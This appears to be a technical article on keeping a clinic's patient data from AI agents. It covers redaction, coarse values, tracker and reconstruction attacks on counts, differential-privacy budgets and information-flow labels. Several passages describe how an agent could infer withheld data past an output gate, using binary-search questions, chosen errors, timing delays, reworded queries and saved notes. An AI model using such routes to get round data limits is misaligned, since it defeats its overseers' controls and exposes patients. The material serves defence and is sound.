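A version of AURA that looked only for eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, left 3 to 14 interviews identifiable. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from choosing the details separately for each text.

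AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger model might identify people that these three could not. Li and colleagues also tested a method that offers one by choosing replacement words partly at random. At its strictest setting, no model identified anyone, but none of the measured information survived. At its loosest setting, it kept 59.3% of the information, and the models identified 4 to 10 people.

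Losing a quarter of the information may be acceptable in a research archive, but it is harder to accept in a complaint, where the missing quarter might include what went wrong. The loss can also be much greater when the rules cover more than identity. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested redaction on 514 emails and essays under policies that protected information such as business plans and financial details. The most thorough method removed 80.9% of the sensitive information that a reader could infer, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless information. Simple masking kept 73% to 85% of the harmless information but removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive information.

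AURA also has a practical problem for the clinic, because its first step gives the original text to a model with web search, which the clinic wants to avoid. The clinic could run that step on invented complaints to learn which details are risky, and then write its own rules. It could instead use the trained model in Wen and Li's test, which learned from records of earlier attacks to mark risky passages. That model needs no search tool and is small enough to run on the clinic's own machines. But it learned from interviews about work, so the clinic would have to test it on complaints first.

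### Giving coarser values

The clinic can also keep a detail but make it less precise. In the district of 10,000 people, replacing each birth date with a ten-year age band reduces the 58,000 combinations to 16, with about 625 people in each. An agent that sees "woman, 60 to 69" can still choose suitable wording, but it can't tell which of those roughly 625 people it is writing to.

There is little evidence yet on how much coarser values help agents finish their work. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) compares them with placeholders. Neither method leaked an exact value. A model given coarser values acceptably answered 3.3% of questions about the original values, while a model given placeholders acceptably answered none. The questions required exact values, so the result provides little evidence about tasks where an age band would be enough. The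 leakage measure also counted only exact values, so it doesn't show what a reader could still infer.

Age bands also protect patients less as details accumulate. An age band, a department and a rough date may each fit hundreds of patients but together fit only one. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their hospital model to take into account everything it had sent about a case. The training rewarded it more for answering correctly, for withholding personal details, and for sending messages that together fit more patients in the register.

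After training, the researchers couldn't narrow any patient's identity to ten or fewer candidates, even by linking visits. Clinical predictions were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than under ordinary delegation with one local model and 15.8 points more accurate with another. These results show that a model can learn to send much less without becoming less accurate. They don't show that withholding details improves predictions, because the training also rewarded correct answers. The method needs a register to train against and thousands of past cases, which a large hospital has and a small clinic probably doesn't.

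### Taking away the search tool

An agent doesn't need web search for reminders or most complaints, so removing it from those tasks loses nothing. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, removing web search cut GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 42.0% to 11.2%.

Removing search helps less with models that have more built-in knowledge. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it, suggesting they had already guessed who the person was. When Wen and Li repeated those interviews without search, the models still identified about 80% of the people.

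These figures probably understate the benefit for most patients. A model can only recognise people it learned about in training, and it is much more likely to have learned about a journalist or film-maker with a public website than about an ordinary patient. A clinic that treats public figures should be more careful.

A tool that searches the clinic's own records may be more dangerous than one that searches the web. Charpentier and Lison had a small model guess the values that people had masked in 127 court judgments. It recovered 15.3% of them exactly when it had access to general material, such as legal reports and case summaries, and 57.2% when it had access to the original judgments. Similarly, an agent that reads a masked complaint and can search the unmasked patient records has what it needs to find the patient. The complaint agent should therefore have no access to the patient database,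 the appointment book or old correspondence.

The agent still has to read the complaint, which may reveal who wrote it. Running the model on the clinic's own machines keeps the writer's identity from outside companies. If the agent must not learn it either, a member of staff has to answer the complaint or write the agent a summary that leaves out the school, the hip and the fair.

The reminder agent is easier to fix because it doesn't need to know the department. The tool that looks up the phone number can also add the department to the message, so the agent sees only an appointment number and a time. The clinic then has to put any special instructions for oncology patients into the tool, since the agent can no longer tell which patients need them.

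## Can permitted answers add up to the withheld data?

The clinic can hide its records from an agent and still let the agent learn facts about them, such as a count that passes an output gate or a yes or no from a quarantined model. An agent can ask hundreds of questions in an hour, so the clinic has to consider what the answers reveal together as well as individually.

### Counting the bits

If each answer has *m* possible values, *k* answers can come back in *m*ᵏ different combinations. Together they carry at most

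log₂(*m*ᵏ) = *k* log₂ *m* bits

Suppose a laboratory result is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the agent may only ask yes-or-no questions about it. The agent first asks whether the result is at least 512, which halves the possibilities, and then keeps halving the remaining range in the same way. After ten questions only one value is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, yet someone reading any single answer in a log would see nothing wrong.

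The formula gives the maximum amount of information the answers can reveal, and many sets of answers reveal less. If the agent asks the same question 100 times, it learns only one bit. But the agent may need fewer bits than the clinic expects. If the patient's age and department already suggest a result between 100 and 131, five questions are enough to identify it.

The clinic has to count every outcome that the agent can tell apart. If each question can end in "yes", "no" or an error, and the agent can choose what causes the error, seven questions are enough to find the laboratory result, because they can distinguish 3⁷ = 2,187 possible values.

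### Subtracting one group from another

An agent can learn about a single patient by subtracting one count from another. Suppose it learns that 37 of the clinic's 200 patients have a certain diagnosis. It then asks about everyone except the patient with appointment 112, and learns that 36 of those 199 have it. The patient with appointment 112 must have the diagnosis. Both groups and both counts are far above any minimum size the clinic might set.

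The same thing can happen without a carefully chosen question. If an agent gets the count every morning, and it rises from 36 to 37 on a day when one new patient joins and nothing else changes, the agent has learned the new patient's diagnosis.

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1970s. Some databases refused to answer questions about groups that were very small or that included nearly everyone. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that such limits almost always fail. In one of its examples, an invented database of 12 university employees answers questions only about groups of two to ten people. The five women earn $90,000 in total and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total, so the only female computer science professor earns $15,000.

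They also found a method that works for anyone in the database. The agent needs one group, called a general tracker, with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members, where *n* is the number of people in the database and *k* is the minimum group size. In a clinic with 200 patients and a minimum of ten, any group of 20 to 180 patients will do, such as the men.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether the clinic's only head teacher has the diagnosis. It doesn't know whether the head teacher is a man or a woman, so it asks how many people in each of these groups have the diagnosis:

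| Group | People with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Men | 16 |
| Women | 21 |
| Men, plus any head teacher | 17 |
| Women, plus any head teacher | 21 |

The last two groups together include the head teacher twice and everyone else once. The agent calculates (17 + 21) − (16 + 21) = 1, so the head teacher has the diagnosis. The same calculation works for salaries, ages or laboratory values.

No general tracker can exist if the minimum size is more than a quarter of the database, which would be 51 patients here. The clinic could then release few useful counts by department, and Denning and colleagues warn that even this doesn't guarantee security. A minimum size still helps prevent accidental disclosure, but it can't protect individual patients from an agent that chooses its own groups.

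### How much error is enough?

Adding small errors to the clinic's counts would not be enough to protect its patients' data. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database with one secret bit per person, such as whether the person has a diagnosis. An attacker asks how many people in various groups have the bit set to 1 and receives answers that are off by a limited amount.

An attacker who gets exact answers could repeat the subtraction above for every patient. Even if the answers are slightly wrong, the attacker can search for a list of all the patients' secret bits that fits every answer within the margin of error. A list that is wrong about many patients would usually conflict with at least one answer, so any list that fits must be mostly right. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, an efficient algorithm can recover almost all the secret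 bits. For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, so rounding each count to the nearest ten would offer little protection against an attacker who asks enough questions.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that this discovery led directly to the modern definition of private data analysis. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) call the general lesson the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which states that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. The law applies to every method of answering questions about private data.

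The risk has affected real data releases. Dwork and Roth describe genetic studies that published only the frequency of each DNA variant among people with a disease. Someone who had a person's DNA could, in theory, use these frequencies to work out whether that person was in the group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to such data from studies they fund.

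### Differential privacy

The main answer to these attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what anyone sees. Let *M* be a procedure that answers a question partly at random. Let *D* and *D*′ be any two databases that differ in one patient's record, and let *S* be any set of possible answers. *M* is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

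With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one patient's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. If an observer thought there was a 50% chance that the patient had the diagnosis, the answer could raise that to at most 52.5%. This limit holds even if the observer already knows every other patient's record.

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a simple way to achieve this, which is to calculate the true answer and add random noise. For a count of patients, the database can draw the noise *z* from a Laplace distribution, whose density is

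(ε/2) × e^(−ε|*z*|)

The average size of the noise is 1/ε. One patient can change the count by at most one, and shifting this curve by one changes its height by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

With ε = 0.1, the average error is ten patients. The agent might get 29 for the whole clinic and 44 for everyone except the patient with appointment 112, and it would learn almost nothing about that patient from the difference.

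An error of ten also makes a count of 37 nearly useless. On a count of 1,000 it is only 1%, so differential privacy suits a hospital's yearly totals much better than a small clinic's daily ones. The clinic must also scale the noise to the most that one patient can change the count. If a patient can miss up to five appointments in the year, the noise added to the count of missed appointments has to be five times larger, averaging 50 at ε = 0.1.

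Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer, which reveals something about every smoker, including those not in the study. If a noisy count shows that nearly all patients in one department have the same illness, the agent can infer that any patient it can see is in that department probably has it.

### Why repeated questions share one budget

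Noise protects a patient less each time the agent asks. If the database adds fresh noise to every reply, the agent can repeat its question and average the replies, and the errors largely cancel. The ε values of the separate answers add up:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

This is what happens when the agent repeats one count with ε = 0.1 each time:

| Times asked | Total ε | Standard deviation of the average | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
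|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14.1 patients | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 patients | 73.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 patients | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 patients | practically 100% |

The last column is a mathematical upper bound, and simple averaging reaches it more slowly. But an agent can ask 1,000 questions in minutes, and the average of the answers is then accurate enough to distinguish 36 from 37 most of the time.

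The clinic therefore needs a privacy budget, a maximum total ε. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) describes the basic rule that the database stops answering when the budget runs out. With a budget of 1, the agent can get ten answers at ε = 0.1 each, or one more accurate answer at ε = 1.

Different questions about the same patients also use the budget, because the agent can combine their answers. An output gate could work like this:

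```
ANSWER(question, cost):
    if the store already holds an answer to this question:
        return the stored answer
    if spent + cost > budget:
        return "budget used up"
    spent = spent + cost
    answer = true count + noise of average size 1 / cost
    store the answer
    return the answer
```

Repeating a question then adds nothing to the total and reveals nothing new. If the agent rewords the question so that the gate doesn't recognise it, the agent gets an answer with fresh noise, but that answer also counts towards the total. The agent must not be able to edit the store or the total.

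The clinic still has to choose ε, and a large value provides very little protection even if a vendor calls the product differentially private. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance for checking such claims.

### Refusing questions, or fixing them in advance

A clinic that needs exact answers might instead record past questions and refuse any new one that would complete an attack. Dwork and Roth identify two problems with this approach, which they call query auditing.

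A refusal can itself reveal withheld data. Suppose the gate refuses a count only when subtracting it from an earlier one would show that a patient has the diagnosis. The agent can then infer the diagnosis from the refusal. The "budget used up" reply above avoids this because it depends on which questions the agent has asked, not on any patient's record.

Finding every dangerous combination can also be impossible in practice. A gate might compare each new group with each earlier one and refuse to answer if the two differ by fewer than ten patients. This would stop the subtraction involving appointment 112. But suppose the clinic has 95 men and 105 women, and the head teacher is a woman. The agent asks about everyone, about the women, and about the men plus any head teacher. Any two of these groups differ by at least 95 patients, but the counts of 37, 21 and 17 still reveal the head teacher's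 diagnosis, because 21 + 17 − 37 = 1. The gate would have to check combinations of three, four or more questions. Dwork and Roth note that with a rich enough query language, no algorithm can always detect even a dangerous pair.

A fixed list of questions is easier to check. The clinic could give the agent only one table each month, showing missed appointments by department. Before the first release, a person can check whether subtracting one figure from another, including figures from different months, would reveal withheld data. Fixed lists also work well with differential privacy, because when all the questions are set in advance, the database can coordinate the noise across them. This should give the most accurate answers for a given ε.

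With a fixed list, the agent can't follow up an unexpected result. The clinic should still use one for a routine report. If the agent has to investigate why missed appointments rose, a budget is better, provided the groups are large enough for the results to be useful despite the noise.

### Budgets in agent systems

Most work on privacy budgets concerns databases, but researchers have begun to apply the idea to agents. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sends a patient's measurements to an outside diagnostic service. The service needs numbers to calculate a medical score, so the agent sends noisy values instead of placeholders.

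If the agent adds fresh noise to each reply, the service can combine the replies to estimate the true value more accurately. RootGuard instead adds noise to each original measurement once, stores the result, and uses it for every later reply. If the service asks for a body mass index, RootGuard calculates it from the stored noisy height and weight. No calculation on those noisy values can reveal more about the original measurements than the values themselves do.

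The researchers tested this on eight medical scores, using US health survey data from 200 men for each. When each request got fresh noise, an attacker's average error in reconstructing the measurements fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. In a version of the attack that used population statistics, it fell from 10.2% to 3.2%. With RootGuard, the extra requests gave the attacker no additional information.

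RootGuard can also make the medical scores more accurate for the same total budget. If the agent plans for several requests, fresh noise divides the budget among all the replies, while RootGuard spends it on the original measurements. At ε = 0.1 per reply, the average errors in the final score were:

| Earlier requests per measurement | Fresh noise | RootGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 13.6% |
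| 2 | 20.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 5.6% |

RootGuard gets this accuracy by adding less noise to each measurement, so the service also receives values closer to the real ones. An operator can use RootGuard's gain to improve accuracy or privacy, but can't use the same gain for both.

Anshumaan and colleagues then ran 21,600 sessions with GPT-5.4 nano making the tool calls. The results closely matched the simulations, and the agent followed the procedure in every session. This is good evidence that ordinary software can manage the noise around a real agent. However, the tests assumed the software had already found every sensitive value, which is often the hardest part.

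RootGuard's ε also gives a much weaker guarantee than the same ε for a count. It applies to each step on a scale of 1,000 steps, so at ε = 0.1, two values 100 steps apart can produce the same noisy output with probabilities that differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The method can hide small differences between results, but not whether a result is normal or dangerously high. Sending a noisy result could therefore still break a rule that the clinic may not reveal that a patient is ill.

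*PlanTwin* (2026) tests a different budget, which limits how much a cloud planning model may learn about each local object. Over 58 tasks in one session, the agent used up the budgets in all ten task domains, and the software completely blocked access to eight objects. The planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. However, context kept from earlier tasks raised the planner's scores in a few domains, so the small drop may understate how much the limits hurt planning.

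Retries need to count toward the privacy budget too. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the total number of private model calls in advance and counting every one, including failed calls and retries. Its example allows four candidate prompts with up to eight attempts each. At ε = 0.025 per call, these 32 calls use a budget of 0.8. If the software counted only the four finished prompts, it would record 0.1.

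A single budget for the whole database can also be wasteful, because different questions involve different patients. *Private-RAG* (2025), which covers systems that answer questions from private documents, describes filters that keep a separate budget for each record and exclude a record once its budget is used up. In a clinic, this could gradually exclude the patients the agent asks about most, making later counts misleading.

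These systems are still new, and their privacy guarantees are hard to compare. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting in document-answering systems, concludes that research has moved from protecting single answers to protecting running services, but that reporting of privacy budgets has not kept up.

### What labels leave out

Noise and budgets limit what answers reveal, while information-flow control uses labels to stop restricted data from reaching the wrong place. Costa and colleagues prove that the kind of label tracking FIDES uses can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which is narrower than its name suggests.

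Call two databases publicly equal, written *d*₁ =ᴸ *d*₂, if they agree on everything the observer may see. Let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent actually took. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =ᴸ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ᴸ *g*(*d*₂)

In other words, if someone repeated exactly the same steps with different secret data, the observer would see the same result. This rules out copying secret data to the observer. For example, a step that emails a diagnosis to a transport company fails the test because changing the diagnosis changes the email.

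But if the agent orders special transport only for patients with a certain diagnosis, as in the earlier example, each order passes the test because it has the same effect whatever the diagnosis is. Explicit secrecy does not cover the choice to place the order, and that choice reveals the diagnosis.

A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this. It requires the observer to see the same thing even if the agent starts over with different secret data and chooses its steps again. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for agents, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They make a common compromise, which web browsers and the Android tracking system TaintDroid also make.

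Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages. Suppose the clinic's agent writes a program that prints "done", but first waits ten seconds if a laboratory result is at least 512. The output gate receives the same word either way, but the agent can learn one bit of the result from the delay. Ten such programs reveal the whole result. An error that occurs only for certain values leaks information in the same way.

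### When the agent is the observer

FIDES mainly protects data from outsiders. Its developers assume that an attacker can see the effects of some tool calls but not what passes between the harness and the model. When the data must be kept from the agent itself, the agent is much better placed than such an attacker to infer it. The agent reads every reply and error message, knows which program produced them because it wrote the program, and can choose each question to get what the last answer left out.

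Explicit secrecy gives no protection here if the agent can use `inspect`, which puts hidden data into its context and only changes the label. The clinic has to treat the context as public and every reply that depends on hidden data as a release. It should return replies in a fixed form and at a fixed time where it can, and run any branch that depends on a diagnosis in ordinary code that doesn't reveal to the agent which branch ran.

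Noninterference is more practical when the session doesn't use the data. The reminder agent's tools don't use diagnoses, so nothing the agent receives should change if a diagnosis changes. The clinic can test this with two sets of invented records that differ only in the diagnoses. It sends the same tool calls to both over repeated runs, and any persistent difference in the replies, errors or response times is a leak.

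The test can't detect guesses from visible details such as the department, because those details stay the same while the diagnosis changes.

### Many sessions, one secret

The clinic may limit each session to one yes-or-no answer about a laboratory result and delete the context afterwards. But if the agent can save each answer in its notes, ten sessions still reveal the full value. Labelling notes by purpose, as the clinic does to keep complaints out of reminder sessions, doesn't help when all ten sessions have the same purpose.

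Answers from different sessions can also be combined, even if the sessions share no memory. If one session reports the count for all 200 patients and another reports the count without appointment 112, a manager or supervising agent with both reports can subtract one count from the other. If sessions use the same reference for a patient, anyone who sees their transcripts can join details that the clinic meant to keep apart.

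A model provider may also be able to link sessions, because they come from the same account. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for businesses that disguise their prices and costs before asking a cloud model for advice. The study used invented firms with known figures, and an attacker that knew how each disguise worked and had typical figures for the industry.

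One disguise replaces the numbers but keeps their order. When the firm used a new secret mapping for each question, the attacker's estimate of a profit margin was within five percentage points of the true value 25.0% of the time after one question and 59.4% after 16. The attacker's recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher with new mappings than with one reused mapping, because each new mapping gave another independent view of the same numbers. The gains remained when the real figures changed by up to 5% between questions.

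The clinic should still create new references for each session. A random reference such as [PHONE_1] contains no information about the phone number, so even a thousand new references reveal nothing about its digits. A disguised or noisy number does contain information about the original, so the clinic should reuse the stored version of any noisy value instead of generating a new one.

The clinic should also attach the privacy budget to the patients' records, so that every session, agent and member of staff draws on the same total. If it gave each day's session a new budget of 1, the total for records that hadn't changed would reach 30 after 30 days, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. A shared budget will eventually run out, and the clinic must then stop answering new questions or accept a weaker guarantee.

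In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco compared nine kinds of protection, including access control, differential privacy, redaction and auditing. They found that combined answers and inference across sessions were the risks with the least protection, and that only information-flow control covered both. They therefore recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection.

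That is sensible advice for a system in which data moves between databases, notes and other agents, because labels can follow the data from one session to the next. Labels don't remove the risk, however. A label on a stored count can stop a later session from reading it, but explicit secrecy still lets an observer learn from the agent's choices, and the software can't label a number that a manager remembers.

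Lahjouji and Colaco rate information-flow control for agents as an emerging technique, and say that nobody has yet combined a privacy budget, an access rule and a protected search into one guarantee for a whole task. They also found no protection that deletes data an agent has already written to memory. Until one exists, it is safest for the clinic to save as little as possible at the end of each session.
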